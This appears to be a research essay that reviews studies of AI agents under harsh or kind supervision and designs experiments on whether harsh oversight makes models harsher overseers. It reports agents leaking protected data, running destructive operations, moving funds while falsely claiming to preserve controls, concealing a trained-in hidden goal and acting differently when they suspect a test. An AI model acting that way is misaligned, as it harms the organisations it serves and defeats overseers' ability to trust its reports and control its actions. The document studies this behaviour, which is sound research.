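In October 2026, Luo and colleagues published results for six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 210 office tasks of Workerville. Each task had 16 configurations, which varied whether the supervisor, the other agents and the model's long-term memory were good, neutral or bad. Three graders checked each run for unauthorised disclosure, destructive operations, and poor work that the model passed off as compliance. The graders agreed with human labels in 95% to 98% of test cases.

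| Outcome | Supportive to adverse supervisor | Favourable to hostile memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised disclosure | 4.3% to 51.1% (+46.8 points) | 3.5% to 40.3% (+36.8 points) |
| Destructive operations | 4.0% to 49.9% (+45.9 points) | 3.4% to 40.0% (+36.6 points) |
| Poor work | 26.2% to 61.0% (+34.7 points) | 23.0% to 56.4% (+33.4 points) |

These effects are large, but part of each comes from the supportive supervisor. On average, models disclosed protected information in 16.5% of runs under a neutral supervisor, so the supportive supervisor accounts for about 11 percentage points of the gap in disclosure. Models also differed a lot in how they responded to an adverse supervisor. Compared with a neutral supervisor, an adverse one raised disclosure by 54.9 points in GPT-5.2 and by 8.8 points in HY-3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent.

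The hostile memories contained resentment, conspiracy theories and stories of earlier teams that had acted first and left approval for later. The researchers supplied these memories, so they weren't the model's own record of its treatment.

Good supervision didn't offset these memories. With hostile memories, the average disclosure rate was 40.9% under a neutral supervisor, 45.5% under a supportive one, and 55.5% when the supervisor was supportive and the other agents also urged caution. Luo and colleagues compared tasks that the same model had completed both with and without the supportive supervisor and cautious peers. Adding the supervisor and peers raised disclosure by 9.5 points, destructive operations by 7.7 and poor work by 16.2.

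About 30% of those pairs are missing, and each model attempted each version of a task only once. Among the pairs used to test the supportive supervisor alone, only about 11% are missing. The finding that support did not help is therefore more reliable than the finding that it made things worse.

### Did abuse cause the misconduct?

Luo and colleagues compare their supervisor result with research in which employees of abusive bosses misbehave more. But the adverse supervisor also asked for the misconduct. In one example, it gave the model a reckless but not hostile order to run a disclosure procedure immediately, switch to another if that failed, and write the justification afterwards.

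To separate the effect of tone from that of instructions, Workerville would need two more supervisors, a rude one who insists on every safety check and a kind one who asks for the leak. If abuse causes misconduct, models should leak more under the rude supervisor than under a polite one who insists on the same checks. If models are just following instructions, the kind supervisor should cause nearly as much misconduct as the adverse one did.

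Obedience seems the better explanation for now. In one run, the other agents encouraged a Qwen model to use a disclosure procedure. Its supervisor was neutral and nobody had mistreated it, but it ran the procedure at all five steps, moving 600 units of funds and sending five emails to an outsider while claiming to preserve controls. In the study by Vijjini and colleagues, models in junior roles were slightly more compliant with harmful requests. Agachan and colleagues argue that models treat a manager's criticism as a social cue to comply, even when the models can't verify the criticism. The managers in their study couldn't punish anyone.

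One result doesn't fit either explanation neatly. Disclosure was 60.1% when two of the three influences were bad but only 50.3% when all three were. If resentment was accumulating, or if the model was following what the influences urged, a third bad influence should have produced more misconduct.

Hostile language alone may have little effect. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports a coding experiment in which Claude agents with disagreeable personalities made personal attacks on each other, including calling one agent an "incompetent fool". The teams still completed about as many milestones as usual (*d* = 0.06). But milestones measure productivity, and a team can finish its software while its members treat each other badly.

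*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, by aleximas, describes the closest AI experiment to the one needed here. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro summarised a technical document as "Worker C" in a team of four. The experiment separately varied the manager's tone (respectful or curt), how the manager reviewed work, how the team shared its pay, and whether workers who performed poorly risked being shut down and replaced. The manager either accepted the work quickly with clear feedback or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. Each model then answered a survey of political attitudes.

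Repeated rejection made the models more doubtful that the system was legitimate, while the manager's tone and the pay made no big difference. The shift was only 2% to 5% of the survey's scale, although for Claude this was an effect size (*d*) of 0.6 because its answers varied so little.

In a smaller follow-up, models wrote a note for a future copy of themselves. In one note, Gemini advised the future copy to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New copies that read notes from the rejected workers also expressed more doubt on average, even though their own manager accepted their work quickly. The new copies had the same parameters as the originals, so the text of the notes must have caused the shift.

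The models may have been playing the familiar character of a frustrated employee, and some of their writing showed that they recognised the study as an experiment. The survey also measured what they said about society, not how they would treat other models. A model that endorses trade unions after its work is rejected without explanation might be kinder to its own subagents, or it might reject their work in the same way.

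Workerville doesn't measure whether models pass on harsh treatment. Its outcomes are based on a five-category checklist of employee misconduct, but Luo and colleagues left out the category for abuse against others because they were studying harm to the organisation. The benchmark could therefore record that a model leaked a payroll file under their adverse supervisor, but not whether the model then bullied anyone.

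### How people pass on unfair treatment

Psychologists have run the missing experiment on people, using money and chores instead of supervision. They call passing on the treatment one has received generalised reciprocity, or paying it forward. In the first of five experiments in *Paying It Forward*, by Gray, Ward and Norton, 100 people played the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split $6 with another. Most of them first received an envelope with $0, $3 or all $6, supposedly left by an earlier player. They then split another $6 with a stranger. A control group split the money without receiving anything first.

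People who had received nothing from the earlier player gave the stranger $1.36 on average, less than the control group. Those who had received the full $6 gave about $3.71, more than the control group but not significantly more than people who had received an equal split. In the second experiment, a die roll also gave people $6 or nothing at the start. The roll didn't significantly affect how much they gave, but the earlier player's greed or generosity did, so being short of money doesn't explain the difference.

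Gray and colleagues conclude that greed spreads more than generosity, based partly on the gap between what people received and what they passed on. That measure is misleading. If everyone gave $2 regardless of how the earlier player had treated them, the gap would be $2 for people who had received nothing and $4 for people who had received $6. Greed would seem to spread more, even though neither had spread. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem, and it still shows that greedy treatment made people less generous.

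The effect was also easy to interrupt. In the last experiment, 165 people were left either two dull tasks or two enjoyable ones, then divided four more tasks, two of them enjoyable, with a stranger. People who had been left dull tasks gave the stranger an average of 0.37 of the two enjoyable ones if they looked at abstract art before dividing them. If they looked at cartoons instead, they gave 0.78, about the same as people who had been left enjoyable tasks.

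*Generalized Negative Reciprocity in the Dictator Game* (Strang, Grote and colleagues, 2016) found that complaining can help too. After an unfair split, women who wrote a message to the person responsible later gave a stranger a median of €4.50 out of €10, compared with €3 for women who only waited. With 92 participants, the evidence is thin, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from zero to €2.

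Whether someone meant to be unfair also matters. In *Behavioral Intention Promotes Generalized Reciprocity*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2020) gave students 30 or 70 of 100 tokens and told them that either another player or a random program had chosen the split.

| Who chose the first split | Tokens passed on after receiving 30 | Tokens passed on after receiving 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Another player | 39.8 | 52.5 |
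| A random program | 45.4 | 47.3 |

The difference in the first row is about 1.4 standard deviations, three times the pooled estimate for maltreatment in families. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, in which students shared out interesting and dull jobs, showed the same pattern.

These effects are large partly because researchers measured them within minutes of the unfair treatment, in an almost identical situation. They show that people can pass on bad treatment to someone uninvolved, but not that a single unfair split changes how anyone behaves a month later, let alone how they raise a child.

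### A chain of three agents

The same design would work with models. Agent A supervises agent B harshly or kindly, and B then supervises agent C. No published study appears to have done this.

Researchers should vary A's treatment of B in one respect at a time, such as threats or unexplained rejections, while keeping B's tasks and the number of revisions the same. A must never ask for anything unsafe or tell B how to manage others, or the experiment would repeat Workerville's mistake. Researchers should write C's work in advance, half of it sound and half faulty, so that every B judges the same material. They could then count B's threats, wrongful rejections and explanations.

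They could also use measures from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), which tested how managers respond when a reviewer insults their subagent. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 comforted the subagent in 43% of cases on average, but none of the five models tested filed a complaint about the reviewer in more than 10%. The study didn't vary how the managers themselves had been treated. Claude and Gemini also showed more concern for models of their own family, so C would need to keep the same model name throughout.

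Varying what B keeps from its time under A is the crucial step. Suppose B makes the following number of threats per hundred rejections.

| How B starts supervising C | After harsh treatment by A | After kind treatment by A |
|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 12 | 4 |
| In a new conversation, with its own notes | 7 | 4 |
| In a new conversation, with every file restored | 4 | 4 |

Here harsh treatment adds eight threats while A's messages are still in the context, and B's notes preserve three of them. The two figures in the last row must match except for chance, because B has the same parameters and input in both cases. A larger difference would mean something survived the wipe, such as an edited instruction file or an angry comment in shared code. The last row therefore checks the procedure. It can't show an effect of training, because that would require B's parameters to differ.

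If B becomes harsher with C, it might only be imitating the language in its context. To test this, some copies of B could read a transcript in which A abuses a different agent. If they became just as harsh with C, being the target of the abuse would have made no difference. Other copies could receive the same rejections but be told that a random program had issued them. People largely stopped passing on unfairness in that situation. If B still passed on the harsh treatment, it would be responding to something other than A's apparent intentions.

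Adding a fourth or fifth agent would show how far harshness spreads along the chain. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016), in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, found that chains of kindness among people faded. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, found a similar pattern in models' opinions on recall votes in Taiwan. Ten social media comments shifted the first agent's judgement, but more than half of the shift had disappeared by the third agent, because each agent partly returned to its own reading of the evidence. More of the shift remained when every agent could see the comments. An abusive manager's messages might likewise do more damage in a memory file that the whole team shares. But harshness could fade more slowly than an opinion, since a model can check an opinion against the facts of a case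 and has no comparable way to check how patient to be with a subagent.

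## What experiment would answer the question?

A chain of three agents can show whether an overseer passes on harshness that is still in its context. To test whether training has such an effect, researchers would have to train many copies of a model, varying only the oversight, and then have every copy supervise the same work in a new conversation with no saved memory. Small open models make this affordable. It is harder to decide what counts as harsh and to train enough copies to tell an effect from chance.

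### Crossing base models with training regimes

Maestripieri separated the effects of birth and rearing by swapping infant monkeys between mothers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, made a similar swap with language models. They fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example answers, with three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as answering differently when only the framing of a question changes. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

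If oversight style works the same way, much of the difference between overseers comes from the base model. Harsh training might also affect one base model and not another, just as Kim and Choi's judges shifted Qwen students but had no established effect on Llama students. The experiment therefore needs at least two base models, with copies of each trained under every regime. The copies start out identical and the regimes are fixed in advance, so a copy's early behaviour can't lead to harsher oversight, as a difficult child's might.

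A checkpoint from earlier in training, such as one of those released with Olmo 3, would be a better starting point than most released chat models, because developers have already attacked those models with adversarial prompts and trained them on the results. The checkpoint would first need brief training on ordinary example answers so that it can follow instructions.

Researchers should compare harshly trained copies with mildly trained ones rather than with the original model, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a Qwen model on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers from none to all. When answering without reasoning first, even the copy trained only on correct advice had a refusal rate for harmful requests 31 percentage points lower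 than the original's. Researchers who compared the copies trained on harmful advice only with the original would have attributed that drop to the harmful advice.

### Three kinds of harshness

The design varies three exposures separately.

| Exposure | Harsh version | Mild version | Like-for-like result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening text | Half of the prompts threaten the model with deletion | The same prompts have a neutral sentence of equal length | More threats |
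| Adversarial messages | 60 in 100 messages from supposed administrators are fraudulent | 2 in 100 are fraudulent | More checks and false accusations |
| Penalty structure | A wrong answer loses nine points | A wrong answer loses nothing | More severe grading and heavier sanctions |

A factorial design combines the harsh and mild versions of each exposure in every way, which gives eight regimes, or 16 cells with two base models. It shows what each exposure does and whether the exposures are worse together. The studies of abused monkeys couldn't show this because abuse and rejection came from the same mothers.

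The threats should appear only in the prompts, because copies that learned to write threats would be imitating an overseer, which is a different route from the one being tested. The penalty has to change the answers' relative scores, since lowering every score equally would have no effect on training.

Threatening text is also unpleasant, and the threat and the unpleasantness may have different effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes small models trained to react as if they believed they were worthless, incapable or unlovable. Those trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" 7 to 16 points more often, a larger shift than the other beliefs produced. But some measures, including confidence and giving up on hard problems, changed with any negative belief. The experiment could therefore include an extra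 group of copies trained on prompts that are equally grim but threaten nobody, such as ones mentioning that an earlier project lost its funding.

Researchers could adapt a method for the adversarial messages from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). That team had Claude invent ways to make a Llama model reveal a hidden goal, then write an opening message for each and question the model over several turns. They paired replies that revealed the goal with replies that concealed it, and trained the model to prefer concealment. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even under types of questioning not used in training. In an experiment on oversight, the attacker would instead try to make the model skip a security check, and training would reward the proper response.

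The arms also have to match on capability. Even with the same tasks and number of training steps, the copies' skill could diverge, for instance because copies that face heavy penalties attempt fewer problems. Researchers should test every copy on ordinary problems and save checkpoints during training. The main comparison should be between copies with equal training, which gives the whole effect of the regime, including any effect on skill. Comparing checkpoints with equal skill suggests how much of the effect remains without that difference, but choosing checkpoints this way can introduce bias because the regime affects skill.

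Testing the overseer at several checkpoints, rather than once early in training, also reduces the risk of missing an effect that appears late. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and looked for broader misbehaviour. Where it appeared, it usually came late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, but its general conduct showed no significant change yet.

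### Work of known quality

Each copy then acts as an orchestrator and receives reports that the researchers wrote in advance, half of them on sound work and half with planted faults. The main measurements should come from the orchestrator's first decision on each report, including any checks it makes before deciding. After that decision, a harsh orchestrator may get different work from its subagent than a gentle one would, which would make the comparison unfair.

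The outcomes are the six parts of an oversight style: grading severity, checks, false accusations, threats, sanctions and explanations. Researchers can measure sanctions by how much budget an overseer removes and how many runs it ends. They should count threats both per hundred reports and per hundred rejections. If harsh training doubled an overseer's rejections without changing the number of threats its subagents received, threats per rejection would halve.

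A copy must be able to tell good work from bad before it can usefully be called severe or lenient. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) checked for this ability in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, where they had models from successive training stages of two model families judge pairs of short stories. Before measuring a judge's taste, they tested whether it preferred a story to the same words in random order. All the judges passed when asked which text was "better", but every trained judge failed when asked which was "more creative", and one preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. A pilot study should find tasks and wording that let every regime's copies tell good work from bad.

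Their study is also the closest existing test of whether training changes how a model judges. Training made the models' own stories more predictable, but no trained judge's estimated preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one percentage point. The data could not rule out an increase of about five points on the story pairs that differed most. The study had only one checkpoint per stage, so it can't show how much judges would vary between training runs.

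For graded work, a Rasch model separates a grader's severity from the quality of what it grades. In the version that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses,

log [*P*(grade *c* + 1) / *P*(grade *c*)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ,

where θ is the quality of the work, ρ is the grader's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ is how hard it is to move from grade *c* to the next. Raising ρ by 1 divides the odds of the higher grade by about 2.7. If a mild grader were equally likely to give a piece 3 or 4, a grader one unit more severe would give it 3 about 2.7 times as often as 4.

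Decisions to accept or reject need a different calculation, because training might change skill and severity together. Let *H* be the share of faulty work that an overseer rejects and *F* the share of sound work that it rejects, and let *z* convert each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

skill = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and tendency to reject = [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

Suppose a mild copy rejects 80% of faulty work and 20% of sound work, while a harsh copy rejects 90% of faulty work and 35% of sound work. Both have a skill of about 1.7, so the harsh copy catches more faults only because it rejects more work of both kinds. Its tendency to reject is 0.45, compared with 0 for the mild copy.

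Researchers should repeat the grading with several wordings of the instructions. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the ranking of graders by severity stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed a lot in English.

### Roles, instructions and controls

Each copy should review the same work as a manager, who can reject it and punish the subagent, and as a peer, who can only comment. If harshly trained copies accuse more often than mildly trained ones in both roles, training has changed how they treat other models' work in general. If the two groups differ only as managers, the effect of training depends on having power. If all copies are harsher as managers by the same amount, the added harshness comes from the role.

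Half of the sessions in each role should include an instruction to be patient, explain every fault and never threaten. If an effect of training disappeared under this instruction, it would still be real, but developers could remove it with a line of text. Adding these sessions requires more conversations but no more training.

Models that can reason before answering should be tested both with reasoning on and with it off. When three-quarters of the medical advice in Kaplan's training data was harmful, the Qwen model gave the acceptable answer to questions about its own power and resources only 1.2 points less often than the control, a difference that could easily be chance. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse. A study that tested overseers only with reasoning on might find no transmission even though training had changed the parameters considerably.

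As a positive control, researchers would train some copies directly on harsh supervisory critiques to check that the test can detect harshness. If those copies supervised no more harshly than the mildly trained ones, the outcome measures would be too insensitive, and a null result for the other regimes would be weak evidence that they have no effect. A few runs per base model should be enough, because the effect ought to be large.

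For a negative control, other copies would learn an unrelated trait, such as the preference for certain cheeses that Khursheed and colleagues taught their models. These copies should change their choice of cheese but supervise as before. If their supervision changed too, the effect of the harsh regimes might not be due to harshness. As a further check, researchers would test every copy twice under identical conditions. Kaplan did this with 40 model configurations, and on the main set of questions the two results differed by 0.6 points on average, close to the true difference of zero.

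### Raters who don't know the training

Software can record verdicts, budget cuts and file checks, but people have to read the transcripts to identify threats and explanations. These raters shouldn't know which regime produced which transcript, so the researchers should shuffle the transcripts and remove file names and any remarks an overseer makes about its training.

People can't read every transcript, so models will do most of the rating, and these models should come from several families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), graders ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other graders ranked the same answers. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a balanced panel's mix of families altered 18.5% of its verdicts.

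Kaplan argues that a rater's biases cancel if they affect a model equally before and after a change. Here the harsh and mild copies share a base model, so a rater's simple favouritism towards its own model family should mostly cancel. But harsh training might also make a copy's writing less typical of its family. A rater from that family could then mark it down for being unfamiliar, and the lower score would look like an effect of the training on how the copy supervises. Raters from unrelated families would be less likely to make this mistake.

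A model rater can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored 300 answers three times each. One gave identical scores all three times for 97% of the answers and the other for 92%, yet their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34. People should therefore rate a sample of the transcripts from every regime, and the researchers should use only model raters whose scores agree well with those human ratings.

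The raters also have to stay the same throughout. The provider of one of Sunkavalli's graders withdrew access partway through the study. Open models with fixed parameters avoid this problem. Researchers who use a commercial rater can regularly have it rescore the same small set to check for changes. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts between versions.

### How many training runs?

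The unit of analysis is the training run, because the regime acts on a whole run and not on individual conversations. To compare two equal groups, the number of runs needed in each is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

Here *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation among runs in the same group. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists.

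| Effect to detect (*d*) | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 251 |
| 0.45 | 78 |
| 1.00 | 16 |

The middle row uses Madigan and colleagues' pooled estimate for families, and 0.25 is that estimate after the rough allowance for confounding. Neither figure is a prediction for models. A pilot with perhaps ten mild runs per base model would give a first estimate of the spread, which researchers could use to convert a difference that matters in practice into *d*.

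In the factorial design, half of all runs have threatening text, half have adversarial messages and half have heavy penalties, so the same runs serve all three comparisons. Ten runs in each of the 16 cells would total 160, with 80 on each side of every comparison. Three separate experiments with 78 runs per group would need 468. But finding out whether one exposure changes the effect of another takes about four times as many runs for a difference of the same size.

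It is tempting to train five copies and give each one hundreds of conversations instead. Conversations from the same run resemble each other, however, because they share whatever chance did to that run's parameters. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the variance between clusters (here, training runs) divided by the total variance. With *k* runs and *m* conversations in each,

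effective number of conversations = *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The denominator is the design effect, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* applies to trials that assign whole classrooms or hospitals to a treatment. For five runs of 200 conversations with ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 conversations are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Adding more conversations to the five runs could never raise that number above 5 / 0.1 = 50. Splitting the same 1,000 conversations into fifty runs of 20 would make them equivalent to about 345.

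Ignoring this can make a chance difference look like a real effect. In the example with five runs, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, would be 4.6 times too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same kind of error in tests of real models, where related questions share a passage of text. Accounting for the grouping made one standard error three times as large. Miller also recommends comparing models question by question, which removes the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. That is easy here because all overseers see the same reports, but it doesn't remove the differences between runs.

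The two calculations use different measures of spread. The figure of 78 runs is based on *d* measured relative to the spread among run averages. If *d* = 0.45 were instead relative to the spread among individual conversations, which is much wider, nine or ten runs per group with 200 conversations each would be enough at ρ = 0.1. A study that reports *d* without saying which spread it used can't be compared with others.

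The amount of variation between training runs is uncertain. When Kaplan repeated the training with different seeds, the results agreed within their margins of error. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, but three did so with only one. A researcher who had trained each of those three only once could have found either a clear effect or none, depending on the seed.

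### Deciding the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis before collecting the data. It stops researchers from choosing, perhaps without realising it, whichever version of the analysis gives the most striking result. Schreiber and Goldstein give an example from the original research on emergent misalignment. A model gave misaligned replies 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers chose after seeing interesting answers, but 6% of the time on the 48 questions they had preregistered.

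The plan has to specify that the main analysis will include every run that is started. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that first made models misaligned and then tested whether further training changed this. Its researchers left out runs in which the first step had failed, which made sense for their question. In a study of transmission, however, leaving out runs in which harsh training had no apparent effect would keep only the copies that had responded to harshness, and so exaggerate its effect.

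Three exposures and six outcomes give 18 comparisons. If the exposures had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 60%. The plan should therefore name a few primary comparisons. Four would separate the main hypotheses by testing the effects of threatening text and of heavy penalties, each on threats and on grading severity. Dividing the 5% threshold by four raises the requirement from 78 to about 110 runs per group. With 14 runs in each cell, the experiment would have 224 runs, or 112 per group, plus the controls.

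### Showing that there is no meaningful effect

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one, since a small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes confusing the two as one of the most widespread misreadings in science. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

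*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to do this with two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose the smallest effect of interest, say 1.8 extra threats per hundred rejections. One test checks whether the data rule out an increase of 1.8 or more, and the other a decrease of 1.8 or more. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, any effect is probably too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1.8 and +1.8.

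Suppose the standard deviation among runs is four threats per hundred rejections, so that the bound of 1.8 corresponds to *d* = 0.45. Suppose also that harshly trained overseers make 0.3 more threats per hundred rejections than mildly trained ones. With 112 runs on each side, the 90% interval for the difference is about −0.6 to 1.2, which is within the bound and supports "no meaningful effect". With ten runs on each side, the interval is about −2.8 to 3.4. Neither result is statistically significant, but the smaller study cannot rule out an effect almost twice the size of the bound.

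The choice of bound depends on how people will use the overseer. An extra 1.8 threats per hundred rejections would add up to 18,000 over a million rejections. The conclusion also applies only to the conditions tested. For example, Kaplan could rule out a shift of more than three points in the model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful, but only with reasoning on.

### Would the results apply to real overseers?

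The study would require 224 training runs, but small models and short training could keep the cost down. *Autorubric* reports a cost of $12 for grading 50 training steps. At that rate, grading 224 runs of that length would cost about $2,700. Computing time for the training and the supervision tests would cost extra. Researchers could limit the risk by starting with the positive control and the two extreme regimes, one with every exposure harsh and one with every exposure mild. If the positive control failed, they could improve the measures before paying for the rest.

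Small models may not behave like the ones that companies use as orchestrators. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became broadly misaligned on both seeds, so a null result in small models would be weak evidence about the largest ones. But Kaplan's models had only eight and nine billion parameters, and harmful advice clearly changed both. The best approach is to run the full grid on small models and then repeat the two extreme regimes on a very large open model.

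The exposures are artificial too, since no developer is likely to threaten a model with deletion in half of its prompts. Varying the share of prompts that contain threats would help. In Kaplan's tests without reasoning, the model's answers worsened by about 5, 15, 30 and 43 points when the harmful share was 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If threats had an effect, researchers could lower their frequency to realistic levels and see whether the effect remained. If even constant threats had no effect, occasional ones probably wouldn't either, although a model might treat a crude threat as fiction and respond differently to a subtle one.

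The most serious worry is that overseers may recognise the test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5.

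If the overseer recognizes that it is in an experiment, that could distort the results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse if it thinks the environment is simulated, and better if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. An overseer might threaten a subagent because it believes the subagent is fictional, or hold back because it suspects the researchers are counting threats.

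If harsh and mild copies recognised the test equally often, much of the distortion would cancel out when researchers compared them. But copies that had seen many fraudulent messages in training might be quicker to suspect a test. They could then behave well in the experiment and harshly in real use, which would hide transmission in the group most likely to become suspicious.

The evidence that such awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering models' internal sense of being tested changed their behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied. It also cites work in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little or no effect on open reasoning models' answers. In Kaplan's study, the questions that looked most like tests showed no more change than the others.

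Realistic material is the best remedy for test awareness. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes methods that replay records of real work and let the model continue from a chosen point. Researchers could cut real orchestrator sessions just after a subagent reports back, insert a sound or faulty report, and have every copy decide what to do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on conversations built in a similar way, and its signs of test awareness were much closer to the level in ordinary use than they were in traditional tests.

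Researchers should still measure test awareness in every regime, by asking separate instances of each copy to classify the sessions as tests or real use. Counting the overseer's remarks about tests isn't enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If awareness differed between regimes, researchers should give the most weight to the most realistic sessions.

### What each result would mean

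The main comparisons are between harsh and mild training, with the same base model, role and instructions.

| Pattern of results | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Threatening text mainly raises threats, adversarial messages mainly raise checks and false accusations, and heavy penalties mainly raise grading severity and sanctions | Like-for-like transmission |
| Each exposure raises most of the harsh measures, including those it doesn't resemble | General harshness |
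| Harshly trained copies threaten less, grade more leniently or punish less than mild copies, and differences in skill don't explain it | Reversal |
| Every primary difference lies within the equivalence bounds, and the positive control worked | No transmission of meaningful size in these models and conditions |
| All copies are harsher as managers than as peers, by the same amount under every regime | A role effect, which is compatible with no transmission |
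| The effect appears in one base model but not the other | Transmission that depends on the base model |
| The intervals include zero but extend beyond the equivalence bounds | Undecided, and more training runs are needed |
| The positive control has no effect, or the negative control changes supervision | A faulty test, which supports none of the four hypotheses |
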